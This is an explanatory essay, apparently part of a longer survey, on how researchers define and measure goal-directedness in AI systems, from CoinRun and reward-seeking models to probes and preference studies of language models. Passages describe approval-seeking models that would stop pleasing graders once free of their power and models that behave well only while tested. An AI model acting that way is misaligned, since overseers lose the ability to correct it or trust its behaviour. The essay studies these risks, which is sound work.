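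Even "it seeks reward" can describe several goals. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* points out that such a model might instead want each of its actions reinforced, or want to be deployed whatever its reward. All of these goals generalise well across training. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake and one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification. The second kind would stop pleasing graders once they no longer had power over it.

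The remedy that worked in CoinRun may not work here. An engineer can move the coin away from the wall so that a program that runs to the wall loses points. But no training example can penalise a machine for correctly predicting what will be rewarded. If the engineer finds that Ana approves of bad drinks and corrects the reward, a machine that seeks approval can learn the new standard. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may therefore change a model's beliefs about its graders without changing its aim.

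### Purposes of its own

According to another tradition, training cannot give a machine any purpose of its own. On *organisational* accounts, a living thing has purposes because it continually produces and repairs the parts that keep it going. The heart's function, for example, is to help keep the animal alive by pumping blood to the body's cells, including the heart's own. *Enactive* accounts add that things matter to a living being because it could die. On this view, food is good for a bacterium regardless of any observer, while things are good or bad for a thermostat only in relation to what somebody wants from it.

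López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, develop a view of this kind. They observe that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all settle into stable behaviour, so stability isn't enough for agency. They distinguish four conditions that people often run together:

- *Autonomy*: the system regenerates the structures that make its own activity possible.
- *Goal-directedness*: its activity is biased towards keeping it viable.
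- *Agency*: it also adjusts its dealings with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen.
- *Open-endedness*: it can remake the standards and possibilities that define its future viability.

They conclude that a language model on its own is not autonomous in this sense, because it doesn't make or maintain its hardware, power supply, sensors or training, or set its own standards of success. They don't rule out artificial agents, since their criteria concern how a system is organised, not what it is made of. A language model could be part of a larger system that maintained itself, but the agent would then be the whole system. They also propose ways to measure these properties, which they describe as preliminary.

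If they are right, "this machine serves Ana" can be true only in the way it is true of the float valve in her toilet tank. The purpose belongs to the people who make and use the machine. When it fails her, it has malfunctioned, and they are responsible. It also matters whose purpose the machine serves, because a manufacturer that trained it to sell more coffee would have given it a purpose that conflicts with Ana's.

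On this view, a purpose is the machine's own because it helps keep the machine going. That is a problem for anyone who hopes to build a machine whose own purpose is to satisfy Ana. A machine that had to repair itself and earn its electricity by pleasing her would have something at stake, but pleasing her would be a means to its own survival, and it might drop her for a customer who supplied more electricity. López-Díaz and Gershenson's last condition allows for a system that comes to care about other things, but it doesn't guarantee that Ana would be one of them.

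Critics can reply that people's purposes are borrowed too. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), Dennett imagines someone who builds a robot to protect them while they hibernate for centuries. The robot has to find energy and avoid danger, and all its goals derive from the sleeper's wish to survive. Dennett argues that people's goals derive from their genes in the same way, because human bodies evolved to preserve those genes. If people's purposes are still their own, a machine's purposes can be its own even though they came from a maker. Defenders of self-maintenance can answer that their test concerns what a system does now, not who designed it. People meet the test by continually rebuilding their own bodies, but Ana's machine doesn't rebuild anything.

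That reply answers Dennett's argument but not the difficulty raised by CoinRun. The program's makers wanted it to collect coins, and nobody wanted it to run past them. If a machine can have only borrowed purposes, it is hard to say who lent it the purpose of running right. López-Díaz and Gershenson could say that running right was never the program's purpose, only an observer's description of what it did. But that description correctly predicted what the program would do at a wall it could pass through, and the purpose its makers intended did not. An engineer who wants to know what Ana's machine will do when her doctor tells her to stop drinking coffee needs that kind of description, whether or not the goal it names is the machine's own.

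## Defining a goal by behaviour

People who watch the CoinRun program can tell from its behaviour alone that it aims to run right. But we can't define a machine with a goal as one that acts as though it were maximising a utility function, because every possible machine fits that definition.

### Every behaviour maximises something

Suppose Ana's machine breaks and pours cold water onto the counter at four every morning. We can define a utility function U that assigns 1 to the history in which the machine does exactly this and 0 to every other history. The broken machine maximises U. Similarly, a brick maximises a utility function that rewards lying still.

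Rohin Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*, raised this *triviality problem* against a common argument about advanced AI. The argument is that a capable system will avoid preferences that let others exploit it, as the dealer exploited the stamp collector, so it will maximise expected utility and therefore pursue goals. But any behaviour is consistent with maximising expected utility, because, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out, a utility function could rank whatever the system has done above all other histories. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts Shah's logic but defends a link between coherence and goals that depends on whether maximising some utility function best explains the behaviour.

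Armstrong and Mindermann used a similar reward function, which gives 1 for whatever a person does, to show that behaviour alone can't reveal what the person wants. For the same reason, an observer can't tell from a machine's behaviour alone whether the machine wants anything.

Knowing more about the machine doesn't help. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) suppose that an observer knows a system's whole policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise. The observer may assume that the system has any beliefs about its surroundings and the goal of making any chosen event happen at least once. They prove that for every deterministic policy, some combination of beliefs and goal makes that policy the only optimal one. For example, the observer could say the broken machine believes that any other action would permanently destroy its chance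 of success. A random policy can't be the only optimal one, because if it is optimal, so is each of the deterministic policies it mixes.

In this framework, an observer can't easily separate the beliefs and the goal they attribute to a machine. Suppose a machine has to get one message to Ana and can't see whether she has received it. It first tries the phone, which works nine times in ten. For its second attempt, it should use whatever would work if the phone had failed, such as the display. An observer could therefore describe the machine as certain that the phone had failed, although a neutral forecaster would put the chance at one in ten.

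McGregor and colleagues see the variety of possible attributions as a strength, because treating a system as an agent is a choice that an observer can make in several ways. They concede that their framework can't determine which attribution is better, and an engineer needs to know which one is.

### The intentional stance

Dennett argues that attributing a goal to a system is justified if it helps to predict what the system will do. He describes three ways to make such predictions. An observer who takes the *physical stance* applies the laws of physics to whatever the system is made of. One who takes the *design stance* assumes that the system will work as it was designed to. One who takes the *intentional stance* works out what a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires would do.

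The intentional stance doesn't help with a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. A thermostat is a borderline case, because the mechanical description "if the room is too cold, start heating" and the goal "keep the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple. The network that chose moves for AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is at the other extreme. A mechanical description of it would consist mostly of a huge list of weights, but anyone can predict a good deal about how it will play from the sentence "it wants to win".

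This gives the engineer a reason to reject the broken machine's utility function. Nobody could write that function without already knowing everything the machine does, so it can't be used to predict anything. The formal definitions that follow all build on this idea or a similar one, but differ in what counts as evidence that a goal explains the behaviour.

### Agent or device

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned the choice between stances into a calculation. They compare two explanations of a system's behaviour. A *device* follows a rule that links each situation to an action. An *agent* has a goal and takes the best action for it, except for a proportion ε of mistakes. If both explanations start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

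P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)].

Suppose Ana's machine chooses between coffee and tea and pours the right drink ten mornings in a row. The observer considers only one goal, giving Ana the right drink, and treats every value of ε from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The probability that an agent pours ten right drinks is then the average of (1 − ε)¹⁰ over those values, which is 1/11.

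If all ten mornings are alike, the device explanation needs only one rule, "pour coffee". Treating every possible probability of coffee as equally likely, it also gives the ten drinks a probability of 1/11, so they don't favour either explanation. If each morning instead has a new combination of Ana's mood, the hour and her doctor's orders, the device explanation needs ten separate rules, and learning one doesn't help to predict another. It then gives each drink a probability of ½, and all ten a probability of 1/1,024. The agent explanation still gives 1/11, so the evidence favours it by about 93 to 1.

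That advantage depends on the observer having thought of the right goal. If the observer considers a hundred equally likely goals and only one fits the behaviour, the agent explanation gets roughly 1/1,100, and the odds are about even.

Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. Each of the agent's possible goals was to reach one of the balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and to what was in the square ahead. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of each path's probability, so lower numbers mean a better explanation.

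| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |
| Heads for one balloon, then turns to another | 64.5 | 92.1, or 30.3 if the goal may change |

The straight path favours an agent by more than 900 to 1. The clumsy path favours an agent even more strongly, because that path is longer and simple reactions would hardly ever lead to that balloon. In the last row, an observer who assumes that goals never change would attribute the path to a device, while one who allows goals to change would attribute the same path to an agent.

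A more general version of the method would consider every computable device and prefer those with shorter programs. This nearly removes the distinction between agents and devices, because a program that finds the best action for a goal is itself a device, and is only slightly longer than the goal's description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising devices for computing time. But the agent explanation isn't penalised for time spent planning, so almost everything might then look like an agent. They propose compensating by counting the length of each goal twice. That may work, but whether a borderline machine counts as an agent would then depend on the size of the correction.

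### What the machine would do if its actions had other effects

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that a method based only on what a system actually does may mistake a rock for an agent if the rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, since it stops the water as well as any valve could. They also point out that a single choice between two options is already too short to compress. They define an agent as a system that would choose differently if its choices had different effects. The rock does not meet this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

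They illustrate this with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way otherwise. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Suppose the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or makes the ice so slippery that the mouse goes the wrong way three times in four. A mouse that wants cheese, and has had enough trials to notice the change, will now choose left.

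Further experiments can show which result the mouse cares about for its own sake. If its position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse should stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese.

The same procedure could separate the two goals that training left confounded in Ana's machine, her approval and her benefit:

1. Change which drink is good for Ana, for instance with a new medicine that makes coffee harmful, and make sure the machine knows. If it pours the same drinks as before, it isn't adapting to her benefit.
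2. If it does adapt, arrange for the approval button to go off at random whatever she drinks, tell the machine, and change which drink is good for her again. A machine that still adapts is pursuing her benefit for its own sake. One that wanted her benefit only for the button's sake has no reason to adapt.
3. Arrange for Ana to receive a random drink whatever the machine chooses. A machine that acts for the sake of results should stop adjusting its choices. If it goes on, the link between her condition and its choices is merely mechanical.

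Kenton and colleagues prove that an algorithm based on such experiments correctly identifies every decision and goal, though only under demanding assumptions. The experimenter must be able to impose any relation between the variables, and every agent must respond optimally to every change. A machine that had the right goal but misunderstood the news about the medicine would appear not to have that goal.

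Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it would carry on as before if someone rewired its heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Once training has stopped, most programs trained by reinforcement learning also count as agents only together with the process that trained them. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them. Like the float valve, a machine with a fixed policy serves Ana only in the sense that her engineer would have built it differently if she had wanted something else.

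### Scoring a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replaced this yes-or-no verdict with a score. They also objected that the earlier method depends on which variables the observer labels as "mechanisms". An observer can draw essentially the same causal model with or without those labels, but the algorithm finds an agent only when the labels are included.

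Their measure, *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is the improvement in prediction that comes from assuming a goal. The observer predicts the system's choices with the Boltzmann formula, picks the value of β that predicts best, and compares the result with guessing at random among n options:

MEG = average of ln P_β(choice) − ln(1/n).

In one example, a piece of cheese is on a mouse's left or right with equal probability, and the mouse can tell which. The mouse heads for the cheese with probability 0.8. Getting the cheese is worth 1, and not getting it is worth −1.

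1. Under the Boltzmann formula, the odds of heading for the cheese are exp(2β) to 1. The mouse's odds are 4 to 1, so the best β is ln 2, or about 0.69.
2. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50.
3. Random guessing gives ln ½ = −0.69.
4. The score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

The score is measured in *nats*, which are like bits but use natural logarithms. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Doubling the value of the cheese halves the best β but doesn't change the score.

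A mouse that *avoids* the cheese with probability 0.8 also scores 0.19, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how unlikely it is that the mouse succeeded or failed by accident. They mention that one could put a minus sign on the score of any system that does worse than chance. An engineer should do this, because otherwise a machine that reliably gave Ana what she least wanted would score as high for serving her as one that reliably gave her what she most wanted.

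MEG avoids triviality by leaving the system's own actions out of the goal. If an observer allows any utility function over actions, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score, including the broken machine's. If the observer considers only some result of those actions, such as how well Ana sleeps, the broken machine scores highly only if that result depends on the water and the machine's choices fit some preference about it. But the observer chooses the variables, so a machine that pursues something nobody thought to measure may get a misleadingly low score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe MEG as the evidence that a set of variables provides about a system's goals.

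Reaching an easy goal is little evidence that a machine was pursuing it. In one test, a machine had to cross a grid to a goal without being blown over a cliff. As the goal region grew from one square to three, the score of the best policy for that goal fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more policies would have done well. When the observer didn't specify the goal and a neural network searched for the one that fitted best, the score stayed between 32 and 36, because the machine always headed for the nearest squares and so its path fitted a narrower goal. By this measure, a machine that serves drinks to someone who is happy with any drink scores zero for pleasing her, even if that is its purpose.

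Suppose the machine's choices affect the approval button only through Ana's satisfaction, and nothing else connects the two. One of their theorems implies that the machine then scores at least as high for pursuing her satisfaction as for pursuing the button. This would be true even if the machine's only goal were to get the button pressed, until it found another way to do so.

MEG also describes a system only in the situations it has met. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin was always at the end, so MEG scores could not have distinguished the goal of reaching the coin from the goal of reaching the end. MacDermott and colleagues suggest applying their measure to behaviour under interventions like those Kenton and colleagues use, which might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave that for later work.

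### Harder to achieve than to describe

Kosoy's definition approaches triviality through complexity. Let C measure how complex something is, taking into account both the length of a program for it and the computing time and memory it uses. A policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least g if there are a utility function U and a set of beliefs ζ such that every policy π′ that does at least as well as π, judged by U and ζ, satisfies

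C(π′) ≥ C(U) + D(ζ) + g.

D(ζ) measures how far the beliefs depart from a standard prior that favours simple worlds. In words, every policy that does as well must be more complex than the goal and the beliefs together, by a margin of g.

Suppose a board game's rules and aim, together with a machine's beliefs, take 5,000 bits to describe, and every program that plays as well as the machine needs at least 100,000. The machine's g is then at least the difference, 95,000 bits. Explaining its play by saying that it wants to win takes far fewer bits than writing a program that plays as well.

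The contrived utility function gives 1 for following π exactly. A program for it has to contain a description of π, so C(U) is about the same as C(π). But π is one of the policies that do well, so the definition requires C(π) to exceed C(U) by g, which means g is close to zero. Hiding the policy in the beliefs, as McGregor and colleagues' construction does, fails for the same reason, because D(ζ) becomes as large as C(π).

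Kosoy first included the amount of computation a program needs because "find the best policy for U and ζ" is a very short program that may take forever to run. Kosoy later noticed that program length alone is enough if no computer can calculate the standard prior exactly.

The definition also handles a proposed goal that is the opposite of the real one better than MEG does. If someone proposes that the skilled player's goal is to lose, a very simple program that resigns on the first move achieves that goal at least as well as the player does, so the margin is negative.

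A drawback of this definition is that only difficult goals count. A thermostat's policy is about as simple as its goal, so its g is near zero, although it is a standard example of a purposeful machine in the tradition that began in 1943. The fixed timetable of drinks that pleases Ana every day also has a low g if a simple machine that asked her each morning would please her as much. On Kenton and colleagues' definition, the timetable is an agent only together with the engineer who wrote it. MEG may give the timetable the highest possible score for pleasing her. The definitions give different results because each describes something different: how much work a goal takes, whether a system adapts, or how well a goal predicts the system's choices.

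Kosoy used g to state a precise version of the conjecture that a capable agent's behaviour nearly determines its goal. If a policy scores highly enough with respect to two different pairs of goal and beliefs, the best policy for one pair should be nearly the best for the other. That would be enough for Kosoy, whose aim is to serve an unknown goal, perhaps with more computing power than its owner has, rather than to identify it uniquely. If the conjecture held, an observer could learn how to serve a capable agent from its behaviour, despite Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. Kosoy now thinks this version of the conjecture is probably false. It is also not known how hard g is to calculate for a given machine.

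### The absent cheese and the second mouse

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their examples mainly target MEG, and some are stronger objections than others.

In one example, the mouse is looking for cheese but there isn't any, so every path is equally good, including random wandering. MEG partly handles this, because MacDermott and colleagues proved that a system scores zero for any goal it can't affect. The proof requires only that every policy have the same expected utility, so it also covers Rajcic and Søgaard's stone, which can't move, and their mouse beside a black hole, which meets the same end whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is also the highest score available in such a case, so all behaviours count as equally goal-directed.

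The reply is weaker if the score measures evidence. A mouse in an empty grid gives no evidence about whether it wants cheese, so its score should be zero. But the mouse may still want cheese, so MEG can't define wanting. Kenton and colleagues' approach handles this case better, because an experimenter can put cheese in the grid and see whether the mouse changes course.

A harder problem is how precisely to specify the goal. The mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and it may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. An experimenter can distinguish any two of these goals by swapping the piece or feeding the mouse first. But every experiment leaves finer distinctions untested, and none of the definitions lists the goals worth distinguishing. Ana's engineer has the same difficulty choosing between "coffee", "caffeine" and "whatever Ana asks for".

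In another example, two mice smell the same cheese, and each chooses its direction while watching the other. Their decisions depend on each other, which makes a loop, and the diagrams behind MEG can't contain loops. If the mice are competing, one that sees the other walk away from the cheese has to decide whether its rival is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Game theory can handle some such cases, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Kenton and colleagues' method allows several agents whose policies depend on each other, if each responds perfectly to the others. That is a strong assumption for mice, and for Ana, who adjusts to her machine while it adjusts to her.

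Looking inside the system may not help either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained another program to identify a network's task from its weights. The program did no better than chance. This result is weak evidence about larger systems, since other researchers have read the state of the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity. But it supports the claim that networks can pursue one goal in many ways.

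Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and the observer's model of it. Samengo (*The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, 2017) reaches a similar view from physics. She considers a gas in two chambers, with a demon that lets molecules through a door in only one direction. Wherever the molecules start, they all end up on the left, so an observer who looks only at the gas could say it "wants" to gather there. An observer who includes the demon's memory finds that the information about where the molecules started has only moved into that memory, and the apparent goal disappears.

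This makes the attribution relative to the observer, but not arbitrary. Samengo remarks that if the demon stopped working at weekends, the claim that the gas wants to shrink would become less accurate, whoever made it. MacDermott and colleagues, who also start from Dennett, could accept most of Rajcic and Søgaard's conclusion. Once an observer has chosen the variables and the candidate goals, the behaviour determines the score, and a poor attribution leads to wrong predictions. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that such measures can be useful tools, but they would prefer to watch how systems behave in realistic simulations, without first specifying the systems' goals. An engineer who does this still has to infer from the simulation what the machine will do in Ana's kitchen.

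### How far behaviour predicts behaviour

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* works out how much such an inference can establish. Bellot, Richens and Everitt make assumptions that favour the observer. They assume that the AI system chooses whatever maximises expected utility according to its own causal model of the world, that the observer can measure that utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and that the model is correct about the effects of every decision in the environment where the observer has watched the system.

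In one example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Forty per cent of its patients have blood pressure at a certain level, and for these patients B always works and A works half the time. The hospital then considers using the AI for people who take a second drug, which holds their blood pressure at that level.

Even with unlimited records and full knowledge of the goal, the observer can't rule out the AI choosing either treatment. The 40% of patients who already had that blood pressure contribute 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.2 to B's advantage over A. The other 60% never had it, so the records don't show how the treatments would work for them if they did, or what the AI believes about it. They could contribute anything from −0.6, if the AI believes that only A would work for them, to +0.6. B's total advantage in the AI's model therefore lies between −0.4 and 0.8.

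If 80% of the patients already had that blood pressure, the known part would be 0.4 and the unknown part at most 0.2 in either direction, so the observer could be sure that the AI would choose B. The more the new situation resembles common old ones, the more the observer can predict from the records. Records from several environments also help.

Other changes make prediction harder. If the AI learns that something about its patients will change, but the observer doesn't know how, the observer can't rule out any decision from the AI's past behaviour. Behaviour also can't reveal some of the AI's beliefs. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer can never tell from behaviour whether the AI thinks a patient would have fared just as well had they belonged to a different group, because the difference it believes in could fall anywhere in a range as wide as the utility scale.

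These limits allow for every internal model that fits the records, including some that no real system would have, so an observer who knows more about how the AI represents the world can narrow them. But the limits also assume that the observer knows the AI's goal, and a real observer may not. Suppose the AI pursues a proxy for the patients' health, and that in training the proxy registered success in at least 90% of the cases where the treatment worked. The guaranteed minimum for B's advantage then falls from −0.4 to −0.64. If the observer doesn't know how the proxy relates to health, it falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and the observer can't use the records to predict what the AI will choose. Similarly, Ana's engineer may know that approval and benefit went together in training, but can't tell from that which drink the machine will pour on the morning after Ana's doctor tells her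 to give up coffee.

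## Testing current AI systems, and what depends on the answer

Suppose the engineer replaces the software in Ana's machine with a language model and writes the purpose into its prompt: "Help Ana." The formal definitions of a goal work best in small worlds where an observer can list every variable, which nobody can do for a system that responds to anything people type. Researchers have therefore built rougher tests for language models. Some measure how fully a model pursues the goal in its prompt, and others check for preferences that no prompt gave it.

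### Trying and being able

A model that fails at a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. A score based on success alone can't tell these apart. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare what a model does with what its measured abilities would allow:

GD = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result).

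A model that uses everything it has scores 1, and one that does no better than chance scores 0.

The tasks involve stacking blocks. In one, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Each block is between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model can measure it any number of times, with a random error of about 10% each time. A single measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by 0.8 cm, but the average of 16 measurements is typically off by 0.2 cm.

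With four blocks to choose from, a random pair averages 15 cm and the tallest pair 17 cm. Suppose a model's towers average 16.2 cm. If it can measure well enough to find the tallest pair every time, its score is (16.2 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.6. If it measures so badly that its best efforts would also average 16.2 cm, its score is 1.

Everitt and colleagues tested each model's abilities one at a time. They asked the model only to estimate a block's height, recorded its errors, and simulated the towers that a model with those errors would build if it always picked the pair of blocks it thought tallest. In other tasks, the model had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes while a fifth of its moves went wrong at random and stray passages from Wikipedia interrupted it.

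"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" reports tests of eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in spring 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full scores for goal-directedness, but most models fell short, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements when estimating block heights was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and continued without taking them.

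The models ranked in roughly the same order on all the tasks, and in mostly the same order when the researchers measured how persistently each model rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score reflects something stable about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not nearly to the level its abilities allowed.

A low score can reflect competing goals rather than a lack of effort. Developers also train models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block 16 times. A model that fully pursues two goals can get the same score as one that only partly pursues a single goal. Everitt and colleagues note that they tested only the goal in the prompt, not any goals that training may have left behind. They also excluded reasoning models, which kept making up the results of their own moves, so the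 study provides little evidence about the models of late 2026.

### A key with no door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of goals that the prompt didn't mention. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and had it move one step at a time to a goal square. The grids ranged from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 and from open floors to mazes. The model did worse on larger grids and on those with more walls, but rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference.

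The researchers then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. A third layout had two equally short routes, one with a useless key on it. The model picked up the key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of these runs, compared with 76% in the same grid without a key.

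The 75% figure is not enough to show that the model wants keys. About 97% of its moves in the grids without a door were optimal, so the figure describes a small number of moves, and some wrong moves would have gone towards the key by chance. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The program that ran past the coin in CoinRun also followed a habit from training, but it usually missed its intended goal, while GPT-OSS-20B reached the goal square in 99% of runs without a door.

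A model may also take a wrong turn because it is mistaken about where it is. To check this, the researchers used *probes*, small programs trained to read information from a model's internal activity. Their main probe predicted what was in a given square from that activity and the square's coordinates. It was right about 70 to 75% of the time, and its estimates of where the model and the goal were had an average error of less than two steps. It located walls less reliably, so the map it recovered was coarse.

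Just before the model answered, another probe could predict the model's next move 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. From activity recorded before the model had started to reason, the probe got five moves in a row right 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing.

Arghal and colleagues found that, on average, 58% of the model's wrong moves in the real grid would have been right on the decoded map. The model may have been heading for the goal but mistaken about the layout when it made these moves. Overall, however, the decoded map matched the model's moves less well than the real grid did, with about 83% of moves optimal on the map and about 87% in the grid. The researchers attribute this to forcing the probe to choose a single position for the goal and for the model. When they allowed several candidate positions, the map accounted for more moves than the real grid did,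 but this also makes any move more likely to count as right.

### What a probe can show

A probe shows that a model's activity contains some information, but the model may never use it. The philosopher David Chalmers notes a related objection to probes in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025), that correlations are easy to find. Editing the activity and watching what the model does gives stronger evidence. Researchers did this successfully with Othello-GPT. When Arghal and colleagues tried it, editing one layer of the network at a time had no effect, and the model's moves changed only when they edited all the layers at once. Their map and plans fit what the model does, but they haven't shown that either causes it.

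Information that a model uses may still not be a goal. Chalmers distinguishes a proposition, such as "Ana is content", from the *attitude* a system has towards it. A machine could believe that Ana is content, aim to make her content, or suppose that she is content and work out what would follow. A probe that detects "Ana is content" could be detecting any of these.

A thermostat shows why the engineer needs more than a probe. It contains two temperatures, the reading and the setting. Once the room has settled at 20 degrees, both are 20, so a probe that finds that number could be detecting either one. Adding two degrees to the reading turns the heating off, while adding two degrees to the setting turns it on. The reading works like a belief and the setting like a goal, and the engineer can tell them apart only from how the thermostat responds when each one changes.

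Chalmers describes a general principle that a system desires something, roughly, when it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. He proposes a long-term project called *thought logging*, which would produce a running list of a system's goals and judgements. For a chess program, the list might include the goal of winning and a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that a certain move would win. Existing methods are far from this. They deal mainly with beliefs, and most need a separate probe for each proposition, so they can't reveal a goal that nobody thought to look for.

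A year earlier, Xu and Rivera's *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) tried to detect goal-directedness without identifying the goal. It compared two kinds of policy, those that do well when only a few states carry a reward and those that do well when rewards are everywhere. Sparse rewards should require more looking ahead, so the paper counted the first kind as more goal-directed. A policy's score is the odds a classifier gives that it belongs to the first kind, so a probability of 80% gives a score of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4.

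They then fine-tuned copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some copies learned from one random token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others from every token. A classifier using the copies' internal activity could tell the two kinds apart, even when they had trained on a different set of problems, and it placed copies trained on ten tokens in between. The classifier therefore detected how the copies were trained, but the experiment didn't test the further assumption that learning from single tokens makes a language model more goal-directed.

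Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that interpreting such findings requires studying what the system does in many settings. One of their examples is the difference between believing something and merely accepting it for practical purposes, as a lawyer may accept a client's innocence in court. Both states can guide action and fit with a person's other views, so a probe might find either. To tell them apart, an observer has to change the stakes or the evidence and see whether the system still acts on the claim.

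In another example, a model wrote a rhyming couplet. Its internal activity indicated that it planned to end on "hat", but the alternative "cat" also influenced the line. One researcher took this as a sign that the model wasn't committed to its plan the way a person would be. Friedman and Duede reply that people also keep a fallback in mind, and choose how to carry out a plan so that the fallback stays open.

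They are right that the meaning of an internal state depends on what it does. But Arghal and colleagues looked inside the model partly because a system with the wrong goal could behave well during a test if that served its goal. An engineer can use both kinds of evidence by first learning from varied behaviour what an internal state does, then checking that state when the behaviour looks fine. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* likewise proposes tests based on interventions, to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those with mechanisms that store them.

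### Preferences that nobody requested

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have preferences of their own. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They then showed 23 models pairs of these descriptions and asked which state of the world each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. Each pair appeared in both orders, because models can favour whichever option comes first.

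They then fitted a utility function in which each outcome x has an average utility μ and a variance σ²:

P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)],

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x has an average utility 1 higher than y and both variances are ½, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples of outcomes formed a circle like the stamp collector's. Probes could also predict the fitted utilities from the models' internal activity. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that one life in Japan was worth about ten in the United States. Larger models were less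 favourable to futures in which their own strong preferences had reversed, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that current models actively resist such changes.

"Utility Engineering" concludes that language models have value systems in a meaningful sense, though later work has questioned how consistent those values are. The paper's formula gives each option x an average utility, μ_x, and a model chooses x over y more than half the time exactly when μ_x is higher than μ_y. Under this formula, the model's majority choices can never form a cycle, such as x over y, y over z, and z over x, so any cycle in the data has to count as noise.

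*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests that assumption and rejects it. In one set of moral dilemmas, a model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. Such patterns remained after the researchers controlled for other explanations, including the order of the options and their labels.

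A mixture of rankings can produce circles like this. Suppose a model uses each of these three rankings a third of the time:

- coffee, tea, water
- tea, water, coffee
- water, coffee, tea.

Suppose a system uses three rankings equally often. The first puts coffee above tea above water, the second tea above water above coffee, and the third water above coffee above tea. It will then choose coffee over tea, tea over water, and water over coffee, each two times in three. Each ranking is consistent, but there is no single order of preference for an observer to find. *From Stability to Inconsistency* (2025) also found that rephrasing moral questions exposes inconsistencies that a single phrasing would hide.

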